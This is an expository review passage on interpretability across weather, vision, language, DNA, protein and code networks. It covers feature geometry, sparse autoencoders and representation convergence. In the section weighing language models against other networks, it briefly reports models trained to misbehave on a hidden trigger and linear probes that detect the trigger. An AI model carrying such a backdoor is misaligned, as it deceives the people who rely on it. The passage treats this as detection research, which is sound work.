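All three models begin with broad patterns and add finer detail in later layers. Large-scale winds are close to their expected physical balance with pressure almost from the start, and smaller-scale winds approach it gradually. Much of the forecast is already present before the first layer. When every layer between the encoder and decoder was skipped, the predicted changes in the 500 hPa surface had a correlation with those in the full forecast of 0.82 in GraphCast and 0.61 in each transformer.

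The translators may exaggerate the progression from broad to fine, because they learn by minimising squared error, which favours leaving out detail they can't predict reliably. The models also differ in ways that match their designs. GraphCast adds detail smoothly, while the two transformers, which change resolution partway through, add it in jumps. Noise in the decoded maps follows the mesh in GraphCast and the patches or attention windows in the transformers.

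All three models learned from ERA5, so their agreement suggests the order in which they build a forecast doesn't depend on attention. It can't show whether that order comes from the physics of the atmosphere or from a more general tendency to reduce the largest errors first. Beylich and colleagues point out that most of the variation in the atmosphere is at large scales, so a model that simply reduced its error quickly would start there too.

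## Do features have the same geometry in every kind of network?

Quite different kinds of networks seem to represent similar quantities with similar shapes, though researchers have worked out only a few cases in detail. An SAE treats every feature as a direction. This suits properties that vary in degree, such as how much fur an image patch shows, but it suits the day of the week less well because the days form a cycle. Researchers have therefore proposed that some features are curves or surfaces, and that others are regions whose points are mixtures of a few prototypes.

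### Directions, curves and regions

In the earlier example of a running vector with two numbers, "dog" was the direction (1, 0). A researcher can steer as far along a direction as they like, since (6, 0) just represents "dog" more strongly.

The days of the week could instead lie on a circle of radius 1, about 51 degrees apart, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). To turn Monday into Tuesday, a researcher has to move the vector along the circle. Adding the Tuesday vector to the Monday vector gives (1.62, 0.78), which is well outside the circle and points halfway between the two days. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements for days, colours and temperatures in Llama-3.1-8B. Moving a vector gradually from Wednesday to Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly.

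A region has prototypes at its corners. If rabbit is (0, 0), fox is (4, 0) and cat is (0, 4), an animal that is half rabbit, a quarter fox and a quarter cat lies at (1, 1). The possible mixtures fill a triangle. Steering towards "fox" should stop at (4, 0), because points further out, such as (8, 0), aren't mixtures of the three animals.

A network could use all three. Bhalla and colleagues write an activation as a sum of points, one from the shape of each active feature:

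$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i,$$

where $S$ is the small set of active features and $\mathcal{M}_i$ is the shape of feature $i$. If every shape is a half-line starting at zero, this is the linear representation hypothesis.

### Regions in DINOv2

The most developed case for regions comes from DINOv2, an image network. Fel, Wang and colleagues (*Into the Rabbit Hull*, October 2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 features on it and found several things that fit poorly with the view that features are sparse, nearly perpendicular directions. Three features were active across the whole dataset and marked the left, right or bottom of the picture. Many directions were more alike than random ones would be, and some pairs were almost exact opposites, such as those for white shirts and black shirts. The patches of a single picture also formed a smooth, low-dimensional set, even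 after the researchers removed information about position.

Directions could explain some of this. Every patch has a position, so a position feature would be active on every patch, whatever the feature's shape. An SAE's strengths can't be negative, so it needs two opposite entries to describe one direction that runs from black to white.

Fel and colleagues instead proposed the Minkowski representation hypothesis, which holds that each token's vector is a sum of points from a few convex regions. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and they call the corners of these regions archetypes. For example, the vector for an image patch showing part of a rabbit might be the sum of a point from an animal region, one from a position region and one from a depth region. The hypothesis is named after the Minkowski sum of two shapes, which is the set of all points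 you can get by adding a point of one to a point of the other.

They derive this structure from attention. If a head attended only to token $j$, it would add the vector $v_j = W_O W_V h_j$.

1. A head adds $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ to token $i$. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so the result is a weighted average, which has to lie in the convex region with the $v_j$ at its corners. If a head has the values (0, 0) and (4, 0) and weights them 75% and 25%, it adds (1, 0). Other weights give other points on the line between the two values.
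2. A second head works the same way. If it has the values (0, 0) and (0, 2) and weights them equally, it adds (0, 1).
3. The layer adds the two results together, which gives (1, 1). Changing both sets of weights can produce any point in a rectangle four units wide and two high. That rectangle is the Minkowski sum of the two lines.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't establish the full hypothesis. The hypothesis requires a fixed set of archetypes, but the values $v_j$ come from the tokens of one picture, so the corners change from picture to picture. It also allows only a few active regions, while every head contributes to every token. The running vector also contains the original token vector and the MLP outputs, which aren't weighted averages. DINOv2's training might supply the fixed archetypes, because it makes the network score pictures and hidden patches against two lists of 128,000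 learned prototypes.

Fel and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary, and each of the three results has another possible explanation.

A straight line from one patch's vector to another's soon left the area where real vectors lie. A path that hopped between neighbouring real vectors stayed close to the data, but it almost had to, given how it was built. The straight-line result is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of convex regions is itself convex and so contains every straight line between its points. The two are compatible only if different patches draw on different regions, or if real vectors fill just part of the space available to them.

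They also rebuilt patches as mixtures of archetypes, and ten archetypes per picture gave a lower error than the SAE. But the SAE has to use the same dictionary for every picture, and the patches of one picture occupy few dimensions, so many methods might do well with ten well-chosen vectors. The archetypes also fell into groups that tended to be active together, as expected if there are separate regions, but features that often occur in the same scenes would form groups too.

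The hypothesis also implies that activations alone can't identify the regions. The 4 × 2 rectangle above is the sum of two lines, but also of two 2 × 1 rectangles. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to tell such cases apart. A steering experiment could test the hypothesis itself. The effect of moving a vector towards an archetype should level off when the vector arrives, while pushing it along a direction should eventually take it to where the network can no longer process it normally.

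### Would the same derivation hold for language models?

The derivation also applies to language models. Their attention weights sum to one, so each head's output lies in a convex region, and the heads' outputs add. Causal attention changes only the number of corners the region has, because the first token can attend to just one value and later tokens can attend to more. Fel and colleagues also cite Park and colleagues, who found categories arranged as convex shapes in language models. The derivation doesn't apply to GraphCast, the graph network for weather, because GraphCast adds messages without weights that sum to one.

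But the region only limits where a vector could be. In the rectangle example, suppose the first head's output moves from (0, 0) to (4, 0) during the first half of a line of text, and the second head's output moves from (0, 0) to (0, 2) during the second half. The heads could produce any point in the rectangle, but their sum only moves along the bottom and then up one side.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that something very similar happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model text with a fixed line width, where it has to predict each line break. To do that, it has to track the number of characters in the current line, although its input is a list of tokens of varying length.

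In the first layer, five important heads each produce an output that lies almost on a straight line, and the sum of these outputs is curved. Each head attends to the previous line break for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Each head switches at a different point, so the sum keeps changing direction as the line of text grows. Heads in the second layer then sharpen the estimate.

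### How Claude counts characters

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe can still predict the count well, explaining 98.5% of its variation, just as height tells you how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase. A successful linear probe therefore doesn't prove that a feature is a straight line.

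The model uses the curve to predict line breaks. Ablating the six dimensions greatly affected predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the part of the vector that represented a count of 42 characters with the part for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

A curve has two advantages over a straight line here. With 150 counts on a straight line, either the line has to be very long or neighbouring counts have to be very close together. A curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. Suppose the model placed a count of $c$ characters at an angle of $2c$ degrees on a circle, and a line width of $w$ at $2w$ degrees. If an attention head turned the count by 10 degrees before comparing them, its score would be

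$$\cos(2w - 2c - 10^\circ),$$

which is highest when five characters remain. On a straight line, the head could only multiply the two numbers, and the product has no peak near the end of the line. Claude's curve is more complicated than a circle, but some of its heads do turn one curve to line up with the other in this way. Several heads with different offsets together show how much room is left.

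The curve also has ripples. Neighbouring counts have similar vectors, more distant ones point in partly opposite directions, and those further away are slightly similar again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this pattern without any language data by placing 100 points in six dimensions, pulling neighbours together and pushing the rest apart. They also note that Gorton found similar ripples among the curve detectors of InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on photographs. So the same geometry can form without attention or text, probably because both networks have to fit a continuous quantity into a few dimensions while keeping its values distinct. V-JEPA 2's neurons for the direction of motion, whose preferred angles cover a circle, may be another case.

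The counting curve also appears in models other than Claude. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the analysis on open models, using text wrapped at 150 characters.

| Model | Variation in position that a linear probe explains | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 87% | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 5 |
| Pythia-410M | 72% | 6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49% | 18 |
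| GPT-2 | 36% | 6 |

In the stronger models, three dimensions captured at least 94% of the variation between the average vectors, fewer than were needed for Claude. But T-Tech used only one line width, which makes the task simpler, and didn't test whether the models use the curve. Size explains little of the difference in accuracy, since GPT-2-XL predicted 20% of line breaks correctly and the smaller Pythia-410M predicted 64%. T-Tech suspects that the training data matter more, which is plausible, but the two models also differ in other ways.

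*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a small transformer as it learns to break lines. The counting curve forms at about the time the predictions become accurate. Ablating the curve's subspace has no effect early in training, but the effect grows as the curve takes shape.

### Evolution in Evo 2 and development in scGPT

In August 2025, Goodfire reported a much larger curved structure in Evo 2, the DNA model that combines convolution with attention. Related bacteria had similar vectors, and distances along a curved surface reflected distances on the evolutionary tree. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce this result in four and a half days with one graphics processor.

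The reproduction covered 2,458 species. For each one, the researchers ran 4,000-letter stretches of DNA through the model, averaged the activations over the second half of each stretch, then averaged across stretches. To measure distance along the surface, they linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and found the shortest path through these links. They also trained a projection onto a flat, ten-dimensional subspace in which angles should match evolutionary distances.

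| Correlation with evolutionary distance | Goodfire | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct angle between vectors (rank correlation) | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Shortest path through neighbours | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Angle in the trained flat subspace | 0.98 | 0.504 |

The reproduction found the same kind of structure, but it was much weaker. Its species came from three files of Evo 2's training data, so they may cover the tree less evenly than Goodfire's did. The gap in the last row is wider than it looks, because Goodfire tested its projection on held-out branches of the tree, while the reproduction reports results on the species used for training. The highest correlation in both studies comes from a flat subspace, so the evolutionary signal doesn't seem to depend on the curvature.

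Evo 2 also may not represent evolution at all. Related bacteria tend to have similar proportions of the letters G and C, and similar frequencies of short sequences. Averaging over many stretches of a genome blurs the individual genes but keeps these statistics. A network could track them because they help it predict the next letter, and it would then place related species close together without representing how they are related. Researchers could test this by calculating distances between species from the short-sequence frequencies alone and checking whether Evo 2's vectors predict the evolutionary tree any better. They could also ablate the subspace, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the counting curve, and see whether Evo 2's predictions get worse.

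A similar claim concerns scGPT, a transformer trained on gene activity in millions of individual cells. A search through its 96 attention heads found a structure of about eight to ten dimensions that follows the development of blood cells. Stem cells lie at one end, and mature cell types lie on separate branches. The search tried many combinations of biological process and fitting method, which raises the risk of a chance match, but the structure also appeared in cells from an independent group of donors.

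As with Evo 2, much of this geometry could come from the input. Cells change gradually as they mature, so their gene activity already forms branching paths before scGPT processes it. A small readout built on the structure ordered cells by maturity better than standard methods did, which suggests that scGPT adds something. But methods that used raw gene activity did better on some tests of sorting cells into stages and branches.

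### What SAEs do to a curve

An SAE represents a curve using straight directions, and its training can favor using more of them than it needs. For example, an SAE with four directions, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, can reconstruct every point on a circle of radius 1 exactly. The point at 45 degrees uses two of these directions at a strength of 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41. With eight evenly spaced directions, the same point uses only one, at a strength of 1. Training penalizes total strength, so it favors the eight directions even though four are enough.

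In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on such a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added dozens of entries. They worry that a common curved feature could take up entries that would otherwise represent rarer features. In one simulation with a single feature of this kind, an SAE with 100 million entries learned only 3 million features.

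That may rarely happen in practice. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature's strength varied, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra entries at about two per dimension. This is probably because each entry switches on at a fixed threshold. On a circle of fixed size, a threshold can pick out a short arc, but if the size varies, the same threshold picks out a long arc for strong inputs and nothing for weak ones. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case real networks resemble.

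Bhalla and colleagues tested five SAE designs and found that SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B split each curve over many overlapping and partly redundant entries. Ideally, a small fixed group of entries would span the few dimensions that contain the curve. For calendar years, some entries were active every ten years, according to the last digit, and others depended on the decade. Claude's counting curve is split in a similar but tidier way, into ten features that each cover a range of counts, with two or three active at a time.

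Splitting a curve among several features makes each feature harder to interpret. T-Tech found that automatic labels often missed that a feature tracked position in the line. Steering one feature can also push a vector off the curve, as in the Monday example. Because two SAEs can split the same curve in different places, curvature might explain some of the instability researchers have found in SAEs for language and weather models.

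Bhalla and colleagues tried to reassemble structures that are split across several features. They grouped features that tend to be active together or to exclude one another, after adjusting for how often each is active. This recovered known structures, such as temperature, and a new one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions did not work. The researchers regard their method as a workaround, because features that belong to several structures blur the groups.

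In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues examined SAEs for images across 27 combinations of three vision networks, three image datasets and three SAE designs. To score a feature, they had a language model describe it from captions of small parts of images, then predict its activation on other images. The average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, even though every SAE reconstructed at least 89% of the variation in the network's activations.

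The standard measures of SAE quality mostly disagreed with these scores and with one another. The linear representation hypothesis leads researchers to expect sparse features with nearly perpendicular directions, but the sparser SAEs had directions that were more alike. This is weak evidence about the networks themselves, because the comparison mixes three SAE designs, and one was hardly sparse, with about half of all features active on every patch. Even if a network's features are directions, a badly trained SAE can fail to find them. The study is better evidence that no single score can certify an SAE than it is that features in image networks aren't linear.

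### Data, architecture or method?

Modular addition separates the effects of data and architecture better than these larger models do, because networks with different architectures can learn exactly the same sums. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, numbers wrap around at 59, and a network represents each number $a$ as a point on a circle, at an angle $\theta_a$ proportional to $a$. It uses several such circles, each with a different constant of proportionality. The circle comes from the data, since the number after 58 is 0.

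What happens next depends on how the network combines the two numbers. If it adds their vectors, the first layer works with

$$(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b),$$

which fills a disc. If it places the vectors side by side, the first layer keeps all four values,

$$(\cos\theta_a,\ \sin\theta_a,\ \cos\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_b),$$

which form a torus, the surface of a ring. Adding the matching values turns the torus into the disc, so the disc contains less information. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 3 and 9 point in opposite directions and cancel to (0, 0), and so do 0 and 6, although the first pair adds up to 0 and the second to 6. The torus keeps the two pairs apart.

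Hundreds of trained networks followed this pattern. Discs formed in nearly all the networks with learned attention, with fixed, uniform attention, or with no attention and the two vectors added together. Tori formed in those that place the vectors side by side. At the output, the shapes in all of them were close to a circle. Here the data determine the general shape and the wiring determines how much of it remains at each stage, while learning where to attend makes almost no difference.

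The larger models don't allow such a clean separation, partly because the method influences which shape a researcher finds. Averaging vectors by a known quantity, as in the counting studies, gives a smooth curve whenever similar values have similar vectors. Fitting mixtures of archetypes gives regions, and training a projection to match an evolutionary tree favours structure that resembles the tree. The counting curve in Claude is more convincing than the regions in DINOv2 or the tree in Evo 2 because of the intervention experiments.

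Even a direct comparison of SAEs can leave the cause of a difference in geometry unclear. Michaud and colleagues measured how closely each SAE entry's direction matched its nearest neighbour's. In InceptionV1, a meaningful fraction of entries had an almost identical neighbour, as would be expected if many entries covered the same curve. In Gemma 2, very few did, and in the SAE they checked, those neighbours were never active. Image features may be more curved than language features, but the difference could also come from the networks' architectures or from the different kinds of SAE used for each. The InceptionV1 SAEs had a penalty that does little to discourage duplicates, so the near-identical entries may be copies of one direction rather than pieces of a curve.

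## Has interpretability been fitted too closely to language models?

Most interpretability studies cover a single kind of network, now usually a language model, so comparisons like the one between InceptionV1 and Gemma 2 are unusual. This focus has probably affected how researchers label features and judge explanations more than it has affected the basic tools, most of which work on other networks after some changes. It is less clear how far the findings extend, since researchers have tested few of them on anything but text.

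### What the charge could mean

Sharkey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the vast majority of mechanistic interpretability research had focused on convolutional image networks and on BERT-like and GPT-like text models. By late 2026, Barez and colleagues found that researchers had developed and tested their methods mainly on transformers that write text from left to right. These are informed judgements, since neither review gives a count.

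The three families are also hard to compare because both text families are transformers and the image family is convolutional. A difference between text and images could therefore come from the data or from the architecture.

Trott compares interpretability to cognitive science, which has long relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. Psychologists can at least say they want to learn about people in general, whereas interpretability researchers seldom say which networks their results are meant to cover. Even for language models alone, nobody has worked out what a representative sample would be.

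An uneven sample matters if it leads to mistakes, such as treating a finding as general when it holds only for text. For example, textbook induction heads attend to the token after the match, but those in a protein model do not.

The tools could also depend on language models generating text from left to right. Barez and colleagues point out that many studies judge what a model is doing by its next token, such as a "yes" or "no" to a harmful request. A diffusion language model also produces text, but it fills in several positions at once, over many steps, so it has no single next-token prediction to examine.

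Finally, the tests could favour what works on text. Researchers usually call a feature interpretable if they can put it into words, which is easier when the input is already made of words. People can see that an image generator handles reflections on water well without having words for what it must track to do so. This may be one reason automatic labels for image features score poorly.

The same habit may distort research on language models. Circuit studies often begin with a familiar concept, such as the indirect object of a sentence, and then look for the components that handle it. If a model relies on a distinction that nobody has named, researchers may never look for it, or may dismiss the feature that represents it as noise.

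### The case for studying other networks

Part of the case concerns safety. Sharkey and colleagues expect the most advanced models to handle several kinds of input by default, and say these models may use new architectures. Methods tried only on text transformers may not work on them. As a small example, a study of text alone would miss the visual attention sinks in models that accept images.

Another reason is that people could learn from what networks have discovered. Sharkey and colleagues describe microscope AI, in which researchers train a network on a large dataset and then interpret it to find the patterns it uses. The chess concepts from AlphaZero are one example. In another, researchers used a convolutional network trained on defendants' mugshots and judges' decisions to study how facial features affect those decisions. In a third, researchers analysed a convolutional network and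 found previously unknown features of an immune cell's form that help predict which proteins it produces.

A language model is a poor substitute for a model trained on scientific data. If ESM-2 has learned a pattern in proteins that biologists have never described, even extensive study of a model trained on their papers is unlikely to reveal it. But few scientists can use microscope AI yet, because it requires expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the scientific subject.

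Other networks may also be easier to study. An image generator can be much smaller than a language model with comparably impressive abilities. Some image networks also have a known correct output. An autoencoder, for example, compresses a picture and then rebuilds it, and the result should match the original. A researcher can therefore measure exactly how much each component increases or reduces the error. This is harder with a language model, because nobody knows the ideal probability of every possible next word in a half-finished sentence. Methods developed on networks with a known correct output might later help with language.

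### Should language models come first?

The main objection to extending mechanistic interpretability beyond language models is that it has yet to solve an important safety problem in any domain. If the approach doesn't work, trying it on more kinds of network won't help, and if it does work on language models, there is no obvious reason why images should need fundamentally different methods. On this view, some variety is a sensible bet and a few checks for unexpected obstacles are worthwhile, but neither is urgent.

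Barez and colleagues provide some support for the first part of this objection. They say the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes AI systems safer is largely untested. They also cite an experiment in which AI agents tried to predict how a model would behave in altered situations. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents with transcripts alone.

Results were more encouraging for models that researchers had trained to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger. Linear probes detected whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 0.99. But this result provides little evidence about circuits, and probes are among the easiest tools to use on other networks.

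The second part of the objection fits much of the evidence on tools. Researchers have adapted patching, the logit lens and SAEs to other networks without replacing the ideas behind them. But edits based on probes worked well in Othello and often failed in Rayworld, even though the two networks had the same transformer design. Someone who had tested these edits only in Othello would have overestimated how well they work elsewhere, so a few checks in other domains can be quite informative.

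The objection applies only to safety. Solving a safety problem in a chatbot wouldn't tell a biologist what ESM-2 has learned about proteins.

### Do vision and language models converge?

Studying mostly language models would do little harm if all large networks came to represent the world in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes something close to this. It argues that photographs and text are partial records of the same reality, so networks trained on either should converge on a shared statistical model of that reality as they grow.

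Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training a network on more tasks narrows its options. A larger network can also represent more solutions, so the best one is more likely to be among them.

To compare networks that take different inputs, they used pictures from Wikipedia with captions. The vision network received the pictures and the language model received the captions. For each picture $i$, they found the $k$ pictures with the most similar vectors, $N_{\text{img}}(i)$, and for its caption, the $k$ captions with the most similar vectors, $N_{\text{text}}(i)$. The score is the average overlap:

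$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_{\text{img}}(i)\cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}.$$

If $k$ is 10 and three of a harbour photograph's neighbours are also neighbours of its caption, the photograph contributes 0.3. The two networks' vectors can have different lengths and axes, because the score depends only on which items are close together.

Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations resembled those of vision networks. The representations of CLIP, which learns from captions, were closest to those of language models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision networks, those that did well on many tasks had representations that were more alike.

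The agreement was still modest. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement on 1,024 captioned pictures with DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. The score was 0.135, which means the two networks shared an average of 1.35 of every ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 of every ten by chance.

In such a small collection, the nearest neighbour may be only loosely related to the original, and two networks can agree because the collection has no closer match. Koepke and colleagues therefore enlarged the collection to 15 million captioned pictures, and the score fell to 0.008. With more pictures available, a vision network can match a car to another photographed from the same angle, while a language model matches the caption to one that names the same make.

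Part of this fall is expected because choosing the same ten items from 15 million is much harder than choosing them from 1,024. When Koepke and colleagues let the neighbourhood grow to 1% of the collection, the agreement stayed steady. But networks that took the same kind of input kept agreeing on small neighbourhoods as the collection grew, so the difficulty of the test can't be the whole explanation. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. They also found that the link between language ability and agreement with vision levels off in more recent models.

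### How the measure affects the answer

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found a different problem, which affects measures that compare all the similarities in a collection at once, the best known being centred kernel alignment (CKA). These measures tend to give larger networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common.

One cause is the length of the vectors. Suppose two networks give each of $n$ inputs unrelated random vectors of lengths $d_x$ and $d_y$, in which every number has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Let $C$ be the table of covariances between the numbers in one network's vectors and those in the other's. The expected sum of its squared entries is

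$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C\rVert^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}.$$

Each entry is usually small but seldom exactly zero, so longer vectors produce more accidental overlap. The shared-neighbour score doesn't have this problem, because chance agreement is $k/(n-1)$ at any vector length.

Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304.

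To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They set a threshold $\tau$ that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, then rescaled the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

For example, suppose a pair of small networks scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and a pair of large ones scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.42. Both have a corrected score of 0.14, so the apparent advantage of the large pair disappears.

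Gröger and colleagues found a similar pattern when they corrected the scores for 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between shared neighbours and language ability stayed near 0.85. The distances to those neighbours differed between networks. The researchers therefore propose a weaker Aristotelian representation hypothesis, in which networks converge only on which inputs are close to one another.

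Koepke and colleagues doubt that even this agreement is as local as it sounds, because in a collection of 1,024 pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours mostly reflect broad categories. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise finds that agreement weakens as the test requires a closer match between distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) suggests describing what two networks share by the full set of tests they pass together, instead of picking one test to decide whether they converge. This is useful because two of these networks can pass a test of broad categories and fail one of fine detail.

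*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) provides the best recent evidence for convergence. It gives each word in a language model's vocabulary the vector that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word at the current position or later, and does the same for each class in an image classifier. A single rotation fitted on some of the words roughly maps one model's vectors onto another's, including those for words left out of the fitting. In an intervention, the researchers rotated a word's vector from a text-only model and added it to some of the picture tokens in a model that accepts images. The second model then reported that object, but only in the part of the picture where the vector had been added.

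This shows more than a similarity score does, because the transferred vector changes what the second model does. However, both models in that test produce words, and the method defines its vectors by their effect on words or named classes, so it could miss anything a vision network represents that has no name.

Even if vision and language models agreed completely, we couldn't assume that findings from one domain hold in all the others. A photograph and its caption describe the same object, but most protein sequences have no accompanying text that contains what a protein model needs to know. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that different kinds of input can carry different information. For example, touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. Models with similar representations may also use different circuits, and the comparison of 162 image networks showed that even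 these don't fully agree with one another.

### What two code models share

In Wilam's study of Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, largely the same programming constructs had the most specialised neurons in both models, but those neurons were clearest at different depths.

The circuits also build up across layers differently in the two models. For six simple Python constructs, including `import` and `break`, the number of active neurons in Qwen rises sharply at layers 2 and 3. In DeepSeek, hardly any are active until layers 10 to 12, after which the number climbs gradually. In both models, the share of neurons specific to a construct is on average two to three times as high for Rust as for Python, but DeepSeek reuses nearly twice as many of these neurons between the two languages as Qwen does.

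In Qwen, nine Rust keywords connected with the language's type system share many of their neurons, but Wilam detected no such group in DeepSeek. The two models therefore differ somewhat in what they represent, although Wilam concludes that universality applies to what networks represent and not to where or how they organise it.

The difference in depth partly depends on the method. Linear probes could distinguish a construct from the same keyword elsewhere with at least 97.6% accuracy at all 28 of Qwen's layers. The information is therefore available throughout, although counting active neurons gives the clearest signal at layers 17 to 19. Wilam warns that a probe or patch at a fixed layer may target the wrong place in another model. Judging by these results, the warning matters more for patching and ablation than for probes.

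The causal evidence is limited to Python in Qwen. Of the seven constructs that Wilam reports in detail, ablating a construct's neurons clearly had the predicted effect for four and only marginally for two. For the seventh, `break`, ablating random neurons had a larger effect than ablating the construct's own neurons.

### Five ways a finding can generalise

Trott's five grounds for comparing components make these distinctions explicit. Trott applies them to language models and considers induction heads a promising case. Applying them to the protein models ESM-3 and ESM-C as well gives a more precise answer than saying that induction heads do or don't transfer.

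| Axis | Induction heads in language models | Induction heads in ESM-3 and ESM-C |
|---|---|---|
| Functional (what they do) | find an earlier match and copy the token after it | find a match on either side and copy the matching amino acid |
| Developmental (when they appear in training) | form along similar paths during training | unknown |
| Positional (how deep they sit) | tend to sit at similar relative depths | middle layers in both models |
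| Relational (what they connect to) | use information from previous-token heads | use information from many position heads and MLP neurons |
| Configurational (their region of weight or activation space) | not established | not established |

The functional match is good, but the relational match is only partial. Which match matters depends on the researcher's purpose. A researcher who wants to stop a protein model from copying needs to know which heads do it, and can find them with a new search. One who wants to predict when copying will appear during training needs to compare how the models develop, which would require versions of a protein model saved at different stages. The models should also be similar in size, since Trott found that larger language models develop previous-token heads earlier in training and more steeply.

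Trott also suggests that a finding is more likely to generalise if it concerns a job that is defined by the tokens the network processes and that directly helps the network with its training task. Induction heads meet both conditions in text and in proteins that contain repeats. By the same reasoning, the circuit that supplies the missing name in a sentence about Isaac and Lucas is a poor candidate, because its definition depends on people's names and grammatical roles. A protein model could share at most some of its parts.
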